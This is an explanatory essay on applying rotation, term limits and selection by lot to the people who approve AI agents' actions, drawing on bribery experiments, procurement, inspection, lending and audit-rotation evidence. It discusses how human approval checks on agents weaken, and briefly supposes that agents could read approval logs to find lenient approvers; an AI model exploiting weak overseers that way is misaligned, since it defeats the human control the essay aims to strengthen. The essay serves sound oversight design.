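# Rotation, term limits and random selection for the people who approve AI actions

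## Who approves AI actions, and what rotation, term limits and lots would change

Sign-off authority is the power to approve or refuse an action before it takes effect. A bank requires a second signature on a large transfer, and police need a judge's warrant to search a house, so someone who did not propose the action can stop it. An AI agent is a program that turns a goal in plain language into a plan and carries it out through other software. Agents can now do much of an organization's work, and many organizations let them do it on condition that a person, called an approver, agrees to the most important steps. Rotation, term limits and selection by lot are old ways of deciding who holds such a power and for how long. Courts, city republics and audit firms have tried them, in some cases for centuries, but hardly anyone has yet tried them on the people who approve what AI agents do.

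An imaginary wholesaler of kitchen equipment has thirty employees and several hundred AI agents. The agents order stock, pay suppliers, maintain the warehouse software and draw up the shifts. Three people have sign-off authority. The finance director approves every payment above $20,000, the chief engineer approves every change to the software that handles customers' money, and the head of personnel approves every dismissal. To pay a $60,000 invoice, an agent files a request with the amount, the recipient and its reasons, and the connection to the bank stays locked unless the finance director approves. If she refuses, the agent can drop the payment or submit a better case.

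OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, lists mandatory human approval of agent actions as one possible safeguard against a model that acts against its makers' intentions. The approval can cover every action or only those that a monitoring program flags. OpenAI also wants more than one person to approve any change to its critical infrastructure. In 2025, it promised that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask users for permission before "actions of consequence".

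A button by itself is not much of a check, though. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and concludes that a human overseer of agents needs to know enough about what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a small error spreads. An overseer who has only the button mainly serves to take the blame afterwards.

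### How time turns approval into power

Before the agents came, the wholesaler's $60,000 invoice would have gone through a buyer, a warehouse clerk who counted the goods and a bookkeeper. None of them had formal power to refuse it, but any of them could have questioned it. With agents in all those jobs, the finance director is the only person left in the chain, so someone who wants a false invoice paid has to fool or bribe one person instead of several. The agents may also spot a false invoice, but whether they report it, and to whom, depends on the people who instruct them. Several hundred agents can raise more requests in a morning than the old staff raised in a month, so the director decides far more than any predecessor did, and fewer colleagues know enough to contradict her.

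Long tenure can cause two problems. One is entrenchment, where an approver becomes hard to replace or overrule. After six years, the chief engineer is the only person who remembers why the payment software has certain odd exceptions, so when the owner wants a second opinion on her refusals, nobody can give one.

Something similar happened on a larger scale at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). It's hard to tell from one episode how much Altman's years in the post protected him and how much investors' fear of losing money did. Still, OpenAI's framework now gives the chief executive the final decision on releasing a model.

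The other problem is capture, in which an approver comes to serve the party she should be checking, or another outside interest, because of a bribe, pressure, friendship or habit. For example, a finance director might play golf every month with a supplier and stop reading that supplier's invoices. She could also stop checking out of habit. If the agents' last two thousand payment requests were all correct, she will probably skim the next one, and the agents are then in effect approving their own payments. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones for this reason.

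This difference affects how much we can learn from older institutions, because nearly all the evidence on rotation, term limits and lots comes from cases where people influenced other people. That evidence applies directly to the golfing supplier but only indirectly to the two thousand correct requests, where no second person is doing the influencing.

### Four devices that are easy to confuse

Rotation moves people out of a post, or out of a pairing with a particular party, on a schedule set in advance. The wholesaler could have the finance director and two colleagues take three-month turns approving payments. Rotation interrupts the relationship between an approver and the people who want something from her. A supplier who spent the winter cultivating the finance director would have to deal with a different approver in April.

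A term limit is the maximum time that one person may hold the post, and is meant to prevent entrenchment. A one-year term that can be renewed indefinitely is not a term limit, although people often confuse the two. Rotation does not imply a limit either, since a finance director who hands over the post in April can return to it in October.

Random selection fills the post by drawing from a pool of eligible people, which takes power from whoever would otherwise make the appointment. An owner who wants a pliable head of personnel can't simply install one, and an ambitious candidate gains nothing by flattering the owner.

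Random assignment keeps the same approvers but picks one of them at random to decide each request. It is meant to stop requesters from choosing or predicting their approver. If a company has three people who approve payments and a supplier has bribed one of them, that person will review about one in three of the supplier's invoices.

An organization can combine these measures in almost any way. It could draw its approvers by lot and let them serve for life, or appoint them directly and assign requests to them at random. The choice depends on which danger worries it most, because a measure that works against one can be useless against another. If the wholesaler's three payment approvers are all old friends of the owner, assigning requests among them at random gives some protection against crooked suppliers but none against the owner. Measures that move people also take authority from someone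 who has learned the work and give it to someone who has not, and knowledge is the first item on Passi and Singh's list of what an overseer needs.

### Who holds the authority in late 2026

Most people who approve AI actions are users of the agents, such as programmers or clerks who click on a prompt. Nobody appoints them as approvers, and they keep the role as long as they keep the job. Government offices often work differently. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on a literature review and interviews with civil servants, describes separate compliance units that give approval at intervals, although agents need continuous supervision.

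Formal terms appear higher up, in bodies that judge whole models or choose the people who run the companies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, is the closest of these to an approval body. It reviews the evidence on a new model's dangerous capabilities and recommends whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one year, and leadership may reappoint them for continuity. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate but gives no interval.

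OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a release. Leadership makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation, although the board can reverse it. The short terms therefore apply to the advisers but not to the person who signs off. They may also do little for the advisers' independence, because if the party under review decides every year who stays, it can drop a member who objects too often.

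These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came near the "critical" threshold for cyberattack.

At OpenAI, the chief executive does not have sole control over releases. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit foundation that controls the business, can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, according to Stokel-Walker. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which keeps him at some distance from the commercial side. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher,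 to its board. Christiano was earlier a founding trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which suggests that the pool for such posts is currently small.

That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, picks overseers but does not approve actions. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a special class of stock lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The *Form S-1* goes further and gives them no authority over daily management, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

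It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the short terms are meant to make the trustees re-evaluate one another frequently. No public rule caps the number of terms. Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the founding group in 2023, was still chair in October 2026. The other four founding trustees had left by then, but there is no published schedule for turnover.

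Short terms don't stop an overseer from hoping for a job at the company he oversees, which is a standard worry about capture. They only make him think about his next job sooner. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There's no public sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee.

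Departures also leave seats empty. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The vacancy turned the trust's majority into a tie, with three directors it had chosen and three it had not. The chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie, so long as he is a director without a conflict of interest. Any scheme that moves people out on a schedule will regularly create such vacancies unless replacements are ready.

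Anthropic plans to give the directors themselves longer terms later. Once most of the co-founders have left, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a raider cannot replace the whole board in one election. Fixed terms can therefore protect the people in office as well as bring in new ones.

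The charter of Meta's Oversight Board limits members to three terms of three years each. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts after the company has made them, so its members do not hold sign-off authority in the strict sense.

### What the law requires and what people have proposed

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making human approval a legal duty. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with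 some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 adds that organizations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how long those people may serve or requires rotating them. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

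There are very few published proposals to rotate the people who approve AI actions or to choose them by lot. OpenAI's expectation that an advisory chair will rotate is about the closest example in current practice. Writing on human approval has mostly covered when an AI must ask and what the approver must understand, but has left open who the approver should be.

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes that AI systems refuse to take consequential actions, such as making a large enough transaction or firing someone, without a human's approval. If AI systems come to outperform people at nearly every job, he argues, companies, and perhaps armies and governments, would be under pressure to let AI run them. The person approving an action would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI may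 need to teach them the background first and perhaps even quiz them. Schulman thinks developers could begin now, since asking before an assistant spends money or hands over a password already protects users against fraud.

Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed" and gave two main reasons. Approval slows everything down, so there will be steady pressure to drop it. He thought the most serious flaw was that once regulators get involved, every threatened occupation will lobby for a rule that keeps AI out of its work. His example was the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union fought for them.

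Both objections concern how many decisions people should keep. Schulman's quiz raises a further difficulty for changing approvers often. If approvers need lessons before they can give informed approval, each new one must be taught from the beginning, and in Schulman's scheme the teacher is the system requesting approval.

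## Finding out whether long relationships are the problem

A company loses expertise when it rotates approvers, so it should first find out what is going wrong. If the wholesaler keeps paying false invoices because its finance director has grown too close to a supplier, rotation should help. But replacing her every three months would not solve the problem if she took a single bribe from a stranger or doesn't know enough to spot a false invoice.

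These cases are hard to tell apart because people hide bribes, and because organizations tend to introduce rotation just after a scandal, when everyone is behaving more carefully anyway. The most useful evidence comes from a laboratory game, which economists have repeated with mixed results, and from a few field studies in which luck or a fixed rule decided how long somebody stayed.

### A bribery game with fixed and changing partners

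In June 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to regularly rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on 54 people, most of them students, at the University of Bonn. Half played firms and half played public officials for 30 rounds, with instructions that never mentioned bribery.

In each round, the firm can offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers even if the official refuses. If she accepts, the firm loses the amount offered and she receives three times as much. An accepted bribe also carries a 0.3% chance that both players lose all their earnings and drop out, which represents getting caught. The official then either decides honestly or does the firm a favour. The favour costs her 6 talers, brings the firm 20 and takes 3 from each of the other 16 people in the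 session, a total loss of 48 talers, which is more than the pair can gain.

Here are the payoffs, in talers, without a bribe and with an accepted bribe of 6:

| | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| No bribe, favour | 56 | 30 | −3 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, favour | 48 | 48 | −3 |

The official ends the round 6 talers better off if she keeps the bribe and decides honestly, whatever its size. A firm that expects this will not offer a bribe. Bribery therefore works only if she feels obliged to return the favour or hopes for another bribe in the next round.

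Abbink compared a new bribery experiment with an earlier one, run with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, in which 18 firms each faced the same official for all 30 rounds. In the new experiment, the computer re-matched firms and officials at random every round, and nobody could tell whom they were playing. The average bribe offered fell from 2.93 talers a round to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which the official did the firm a favour fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

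Bribers and officials both contributed to the fall in favours. Abbink doesn't say how much of it came from each, but if officials had kept granting as many favours per taler, the smaller bribes alone would have cut the share of favours to about 24%. By this rough estimate, bribers account for about two thirds of the fall and officials for the rest. The officials' part is less certain. They returned favours significantly less often overall, but when Abbink looked at small and large bribes separately, the differences were too weak to rule out chance with much confidence.

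When partners kept changing, officials accepted bribes about as readily but then decided honestly more often. Firms also lost the means to reward them. With a fixed partner, a firm's average offer was 3.43 talers higher after a favour than after an honest decision. With changing partners, the gap was only 1.20 talers, and the higher offer went to the next official, who had not done the favour.

The game leaves out the loss of experience that rotation causes. Nobody in it needs training, and an official decides as competently in her first round as in her thirtieth. It also gives officials a new partner for every decision, which is more rotation than any office could manage. A real official who moves every three years may decide on the same firm's applications dozens of times before she leaves.

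Anonymity is the other big gap between the experiment and real offices. Abbink kept everyone anonymous in both versions, so the comparison between them is fair, but real officials have names and reputations. An official known for taking bribes can carry that reputation to her next post, where firms can ask around about her. AI agents might not need to ask, because if a company logs who approved what, any agent that can read the log can learn which approvers are lenient.

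### Officials changed more reliably than bribers

Later experiments mostly agree about how rotation affects officials, but not about how it affects firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, had Chinese and German participants play a bribery game with fixed and changing partners. In both countries, officials who had taken a bribe returned the favour less often when partners changed. The German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes. The Chinese firms' offers did not change significantly.

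Officials in these games can take a bribe without returning the favour, and this risk may put firms off. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, removed the risk by committing officials to return the favour for any bribe they accepted. Under rotation, just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted a smaller share of them and made fewer harmful decisions. Firms kept offering bribes although officials rarely accepted them, which looks irrational. Fisar and colleagues find this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, particularly when they lose little by it.

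One experiment contradicts Abbink. The Czech study *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) modified the game and varied the number of rounds between rotations. It found more bribery with rotation than without it, and the length of the interval made no difference. So the laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect that rotation makes officials less willing to do favours, but a company should not count on it to reduce the number of offers.

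These games also require a briber with something to give, so they are a poor fit for an AI agent that has no money of its own and is only trying to get its request approved. Better evidence for that case comes from people whose judgment got worse even though nobody bribed them.

### Mayors and the firms that win their contracts

Italian towns must put their building works out to tender, and firms compete by offering a discount on a maximum price set by an engineer. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci used records of 28,058 auctions held between 2000 and 2005 to ask whether the results get worse the longer a mayor stays in office.

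Simply comparing new and long-serving mayors could mislead. Corrupt mayors might last longer because favours win votes, or voters might throw them out sooner. So Coviello and Gagliarducci looked at close elections, where the sitting mayor barely won another term or barely lost to a newcomer. Luck largely decides such elections, which makes the two groups of towns comparable.

An additional term in office cut the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by 5.7%. That added only about €3,400 to the cost of an average €540,000 project. The change in who won was larger. Firms from the same region won 5% more often, and the largest share of a term's contracts won by a single firm rose by a quarter. Coviello and Gagliarducci's plots of the raw results from close elections show a break in the number of bidders and in repeat winners, but none in the discount or in regional winners.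 The effect on cost is therefore less certain than the drop in bidders.

A law of March 1993 limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier, so a mayor who first took office just before the law could stay one term longer than one who took office just after it. A second method, comparing these two groups of mayors, gave similar results.

The evidence suggests that long-serving mayors were not paying more for better work. Their projects ran later, and they also paid more for standardized goods and services, where quality varies less. Carelessness at the end of a career doesn't explain the pattern either. Mayors who were legally barred from running again attracted about 10% more bidders than other mayors, possibly because many of them hoped for another local office.

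Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that any mayor did anything wrong, but they offer a clue about how the relationship might work. A manager picked by the mayor runs the auctions, and newly elected mayors are more likely to replace that manager. A company that rotates its approvers but keeps the same assistant preparing their files might therefore leave the most important relationship in place.

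This study resembles the case of the golfing supplier, and a company could count the same things in its own purchasing records. It could check whether fewer suppliers compete, and one of them gets a growing share of the orders, the longer an approver stays in the post.

### Inspectors who stop looking

Restaurant inspections in Florida are the clearest example of a check that weakens without any bribe. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. They allowed for some inspectors being stricter than others, and think the likely reason is that an inspector looks harder at a restaurant on the first visit than on later ones.

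This carries over quite well to the finance director who skims a request because the last two thousand were correct. The effect wears off worryingly fast. In Florida, the decline showed up by the second visit. An approver who handles a hundred requests a day might become less careful by lunchtime on her first day, and she would then spend very little of a three-month turn at her most careful. Nobody has measured this for AI approvals. A company could do so cheaply by having a second person re-decide a sample of requests from an approver's first week and from her tenth, without seeing the original decisions. Using the same reviewer for both weeks would keep differences in strictness between reviewers from affecting the comparison.

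### Loan officers who report bad news before they leave

Approvers may also hide their own mistakes. Someone who approved an agent's plan in January has a reason not to admit in June that it is failing. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied this problem in the Argentine business of a multinational bank. The bank's loan officers recommended how much to lend to each firm and rated every month how likely the firm was to repay, so bad ratings reflected on their own lending. The bank's rules recommended moving a firm to a different officer after three years.

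Hertzberg and colleagues explain the officers' behaviour with a small model. A skilled officer's loans turn out well with probability *p*, and she notices a bad loan with probability *q*, where both are greater than one half. For an unskilled officer, the probabilities are 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. If *p* is greater than *q*, a bad loan hurts the officer's reputation more than spotting it helps, so at first she keeps quiet and hopes that the firm recovers. Her successor did not make the loan, has no reason to hide the problem, and has an even chance of noticing it. If the successor notices it, the first officer looks bad both for making the loan and for missing the trouble. The first officer therefore has more reason to report it herself as the handover approaches.

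The bank's records, which cover 100 officers and 1,248 firms, fit this account. Officers rated firms from 1 (safest) to 5. Hertzberg and colleagues compared default rates after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than borrowers rated 1, so the officers' ratings didn't help the bank tell which of these firms were safer. At the end of the third year, when a change of officer was likely, borrowers rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than borrowers rated 1.

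Two checks make the result more convincing. The ratings improved in the third year even when the bank ended up leaving the officer in place, so expecting to be replaced was enough to improve them. A second set of ratings, which a computer produced from accounts and repayment records without the officer's judgment, did not change as the third year ended.

An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms, but the drop was two to four times larger if her successor downgraded the firm instead. Officers in the oldest quarter of the staff did not change their reporting as rotation approached, perhaps because their reputations were already settled. A company that relies on approaching rotation to make approvers report problems should not expect much effect on its most senior ones.

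### Rotation fails when the successor can't check

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020), a study of one-year loans to farmers by an Indian state-owned bank, points the other way. The bank moved its officers after about three years, so an officer near the end of her time in a branch knew that somebody else would collect on her latest loans. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

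Bhowal and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of information the loan officers had. The Argentine firms had accounts, loan documents and interest payments, which a new officer could check. The Indian farmers had no financial reports and paid no taxes, and the officer relied largely on her impression of them. If such a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or her replacement had been slow to collect, so neither had much reason to try hard.

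The defaults might also be explained by the new officer's need to learn the job or the loss of a personal tie with the farmer. But loans that the bank had planned to reassign and then left with the original officer also did worse, which suggests that the officer had chosen them less carefully. Departing officers did stay careful where a successor could easily check the record. Near the end of their terms, they were less likely to lend to farmers who had failed to repay before.

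The two banks suggest that a company should look at its approval records before it decides to rotate approvers. If the record of a payment contains the invoice, the agent's stated reasons and the approver's own note on what she checked, her successor can find her mistakes, so she has a reason to be careful. If the record shows only that she clicked to approve, the company may get the same result as the Indian bank.

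Several countries already require audit firms to change the partner in charge of a client. Italy's municipal auditors and Madagascar's customs are test cases for choosing the checker by lot. All these arrangements are based on the assumption that the next checker will be able and willing to do better than the last.

### Cases that rotation cannot fix

- The harm comes from one-off bribes. Abbink's example is the choice of Olympic venues, where bribes have changed hands although a candidate city and a committee member would not deal with each other again. A supplier who needs only one large false invoice approved can make an offer to whoever is on duty. The warning sign is a loss on a single big decision, with a party the approver had not dealt with before.

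- The whole pool is captured. If every approver owes her job to the same manager, or relies on a summary written by the agents that want approval, the next one will decide much as the last one did. Adding a second signature may not help. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found more corruption when groups made the decisions than when individuals did, among bribers and officials alike. A company should suspect this if approvals look the same after a change of approver and an outsider who goes through them finds problems.

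- The approvers lack the skill to judge. A company can test for this by slipping a few requests with known errors into the queue. If newcomers and veterans miss them equally often, the trouble is training, or requests that nobody could judge in the time allowed. Frequent moves would then make matters worse, because people would leave just as they were learning what to look for.

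## Changing the person or the whole firm: evidence from company audits

The largest body of evidence on replacing a checker comes from company audits, where governments and professional bodies have required rotation since the 1970s. An auditor examines a company's annual accounts and gives a formal opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. The company pays the auditor, so an audit firm that wants to keep the client has a reason not to upset its managers.

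Rotation can replace either the person or the firm. An audit firm puts a lead partner in charge of each client's audit. Partner rotation gives the client a new lead partner from the same firm. Firm rotation brings in a different firm, with new people at every level. The wholesaler has a similar choice with its payments. It can replace only the finance director, or it can also replace the assistant, the checklist and the monitoring software that she relied on.

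### The rules, and the countries that changed their minds

In 1978, American accountants began requiring a new lead partner on a company's audit every seven years. Congress cut the limit to five years in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The limit also covers the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, and both must then stay away from the client for five years. The United States has never required companies to change audit firms. Its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, raised the idea in 2011, but most of the 684 letters it received opposed it, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid it, according to Florio (2024), *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*.

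Since 2016 the European Union has required both kinds of rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers. A partner must leave after seven years and stay away for three, while a firm must leave after ten and stay away for four. Member states can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly, as explained by Federsel, in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*

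Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, but in several other countries the rule did not last:

| Country | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Every nine years, first introduced in 1975 | Still in force |
| Canada | Every two years, for banks | Dropped in 1991 |
| Spain | Every nine years, from 1988 | Dropped in 1995, returned with the EU rule |
| Austria | Every six years, from 2001 | Dropped in 2004, returned with the EU rule |
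| Singapore | Every five years, for local banks, from 2002 | Suspended in 2008 |
| South Korea | Every six years, from 2006 | Parliament voted for repeal in 2009 |
| South Africa | Every ten years, from April 2023 | Court set the rule aside in May 2023 |

These reversals are weak evidence about whether firm rotation works. A Spanish official said that the rule had already increased competition and that companies were paying too much to train new auditors. In Singapore, the concern was that changing auditors would cost too much during the financial crisis. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, finds this odd because most audit failures come to light when companies fail. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the regulator had no power to make the rule, and did not decide whether the rule would have improved audits.

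### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

A new auditor has no stake in earlier judgments and may notice what the previous one had stopped checking. Forced rotation also weakens the auditor's financial tie to the client. Lennox gives the example of an auditor who earns $10 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years, so losing the client over a disagreement would cost $100. If the auditor had to leave in five years anyway, the loss would be only $50, and the auditor would have less reason to give in to the client.

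The main argument against rotation is that the new auditor doesn't know the business. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) reports that American partners have told researchers they need up to three years to understand a new client fully. Under a five-year limit, a partner could have only two years of fully understanding the client. A fixed end date also gives auditors less reason to learn things that are useful only for that client.

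In her last year with a client, an auditor might save effort for clients she will keep, or she might take extra care because a successor will soon look through her work. The Indian and Argentine loan officers showed both patterns.

Partner rotation is cheaper than changing the firm because the files and most of the team stay, but that continuity may also mean that less changes. A new partner may not want to criticize a colleague, and the managers and junior staff who do much of the testing may have known the client for years.

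### How researchers measure an audit

Researchers can rarely see how well an auditor worked, so they use indirect measures. The most common is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the gap between the profit a company reports and the cash it takes in. The gap often has an ordinary cause. If a wholesaler delivers $1 million of ovens in December and the customer pays in February, it records the profit in one year and the cash in the next. Researchers estimate how big the gap should normally be for such a company and treat the rest, the abnormal part, as a sign of manipulation or error that the auditor let through.

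Lennox doubts that this reliably measures audit quality. The estimate of a normal gap may be wrong, and honest managers produce good accounts even with a lazy auditor. Auditors may also work hardest on the clients they trust least, so the worst accounts can get the most careful audits.

Other studies count restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. These have the opposite problem, because undetected errors are never counted. If restatements rise after a new partner arrives, she may be missing more errors or finding more of her predecessor's. A company that measures its approvers by how many AI requests they refuse will face the same ambiguity, unless it also plants requests with known errors.

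### Why 128 studies disagree

Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 found it beneficial, 41 found it harmful and 33 found no clear effect, while the other 11 reached different conclusions about partner and firm rotation. Each study counts equally in these totals, so a survey of 21 people has the same weight as a database with tens of thousands of entries.

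Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers looked. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 took place in countries that had never required it, and 26 of the 80 were American. Many of them compared companies that had recently changed auditors with companies that had kept theirs. But companies often change auditors because they dismissed the last one in a dispute or it resigned over bad accounts. These companies would look worse even if changing auditors did no harm.

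Studies of countries that have actually required firm rotation are more favourable to it. Florio found no study of company records from Brazil, Italy, Nigeria or Turkey in which firm rotation lowered audit quality. In Indonesia and South Korea, however, quality fell under firm rotation and recovered after the rule ended. One study found no change in audit quality after Spain dropped its rule, but that result can mislead because Spain dropped the rule two years before any company would have had to change firms.

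### Changing only the partner

The best American evidence comes from confidential records that audit firms gave the regulator. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used them to follow 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The five-year limit forced 62% of the 3,852 partner changes in the records.

On most measures, audit quality neither fell during a partner's term nor improved when a new one arrived. The exception was restatements, which companies announced more often in the two years after a change, possibly because new partners were finding old errors. The sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets, so a large effect on that measure would have shown up.

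Keeping quality steady took more hours from the audit team in a new partner's first year, and the firm charged less that year. Over the following years, hours fell and fees rose. For large clients, partners put in extra time in the year before a change, which fits reports that the incoming partner shadows the outgoing one before taking over.

Either five years is too short for much harm to develop, or American inspections and lawsuits keep auditors careful anyway. Gipper and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because every partner had to leave by the fifth year. Data from Australia before it introduced a limit in 2004 suggest that longer terms can do harm. Partners who had stayed more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling client might go under. Their clients were also more likely to barely meet their profit targets, although abnormal accruals were no different.

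Some American audit firms moved partners off an audit before their five years were up. Where no retirement, promotion or similar event explained the move, restatements and bad inspection results had been more common beforehand. Firms seem to have been removing some weak partners early, and a company that rotates its approvers would also need to remove weak ones before their terms end.

Chinese data provide a more direct measure. The finance ministry collects companies' profit figures from before and after the audit, so a difference shows that the auditor found something and made the company correct it. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used these corrections for listed companies between 2006 and 2010. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year. The last-year result resembles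 that of the Argentine loan officers, who reported more bad news when a successor was about to look. The first-year result is a little weaker as evidence that a new partner notices more, since managers might also try more tricks on a newcomer and get caught.

Enforcement may explain why results from China and the United States differ. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) found that, in a sample of 273 Chinese companies, audits were better for three years after a forced change of partner. The gains were largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Rotation did not help where the legal system was more developed.

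Chinese audit partners could return to a client after two years away, and *rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that those who did tended to treat their old clients more favourably. CUHK Business School cites close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors as another reason to doubt China's rotation rule. A company that replaces its AI approvers with their friends, or lets them return after a short break, is likely to have similar problems.

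### Changing the whole firm

Federsel measured whether a new auditor focuses on different issues. Auditors in the EU must publish the key audit matters, the issues that needed the most attention. Federsel compared these from year to year in 6,103 annual reports published between 2018 and 2022 by 1,542 companies in 29 European countries. When the audit partner and firm stayed the same, on average 19% of the matters in a report were new. The share was 22% after a change of partner and 37% after a change of firm. Allowing for differences between the companies, a new firm added 18.2 percentage points and a new partner 2.9.

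A different list may not be better, since each firm has its own habits and templates. The effect also lasted only for the year of the change. Still, it suggests that people who share training, files and colleagues look for much the same problems. This probably also applies to approvers of AI actions if each new one inherits the old checklist and monitoring program. A company could count how many of a new approver's questions her predecessor never asked.

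Biswas and colleagues found some sign of better audits after a change of firm. They studied 25,756 annual accounts of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, with accruals as the only available measure of audit quality. Accruals did not change when a new partner from the same firm took over. When the firm changed, they were no better in the first year but improved from the second year on, even compared with the old partner's last year. Australian law requires only partner rotation, so these companies were not changing firms under a rotation rule, and some may have been tidying up their accounts for other reasons. Only 17% of the changes in the study happened because a partner had reached the five-year limit.

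Italy has both partner and firm rotation, and the evidence there favours changing the partner. Federsel cites a 2021 study by Horton and colleagues in which partner rotation accounted for the better audits and firm rotation added nothing. A limit on the firm can also leave a new partner with little time on a client. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) looks at Italian partners in this position. If a firm can stay for nine years and its first partner leaves after seven, the second partner has two years, less than American partners think they need to understand a client.

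Opponents of rotation also worry about opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will go easy on it. If the law makes every company change auditors, a company can switch to a softer one and appear to be just following the law. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) tested this in South Korea, which for some years required companies to keep an auditor for three years and, from 2006, to change firms after six. The study used 7,456 annual observations of companies under one rule or the other. It used data from companies that were free to choose to estimate whether each company under a rule would probably get a better opinion by staying or by switching, and then checked whether the law had required the option the company would have preferred.

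Companies gained when they had to keep an auditor they probably wanted to keep. Their odds of an unfavourable opinion were about 19% lower than those of other companies that had to stay with their auditor, and their accruals looked worse. They were also less likely to leave once they were free to choose. Companies forced to switch gained nothing when they probably wanted to switch anyway.

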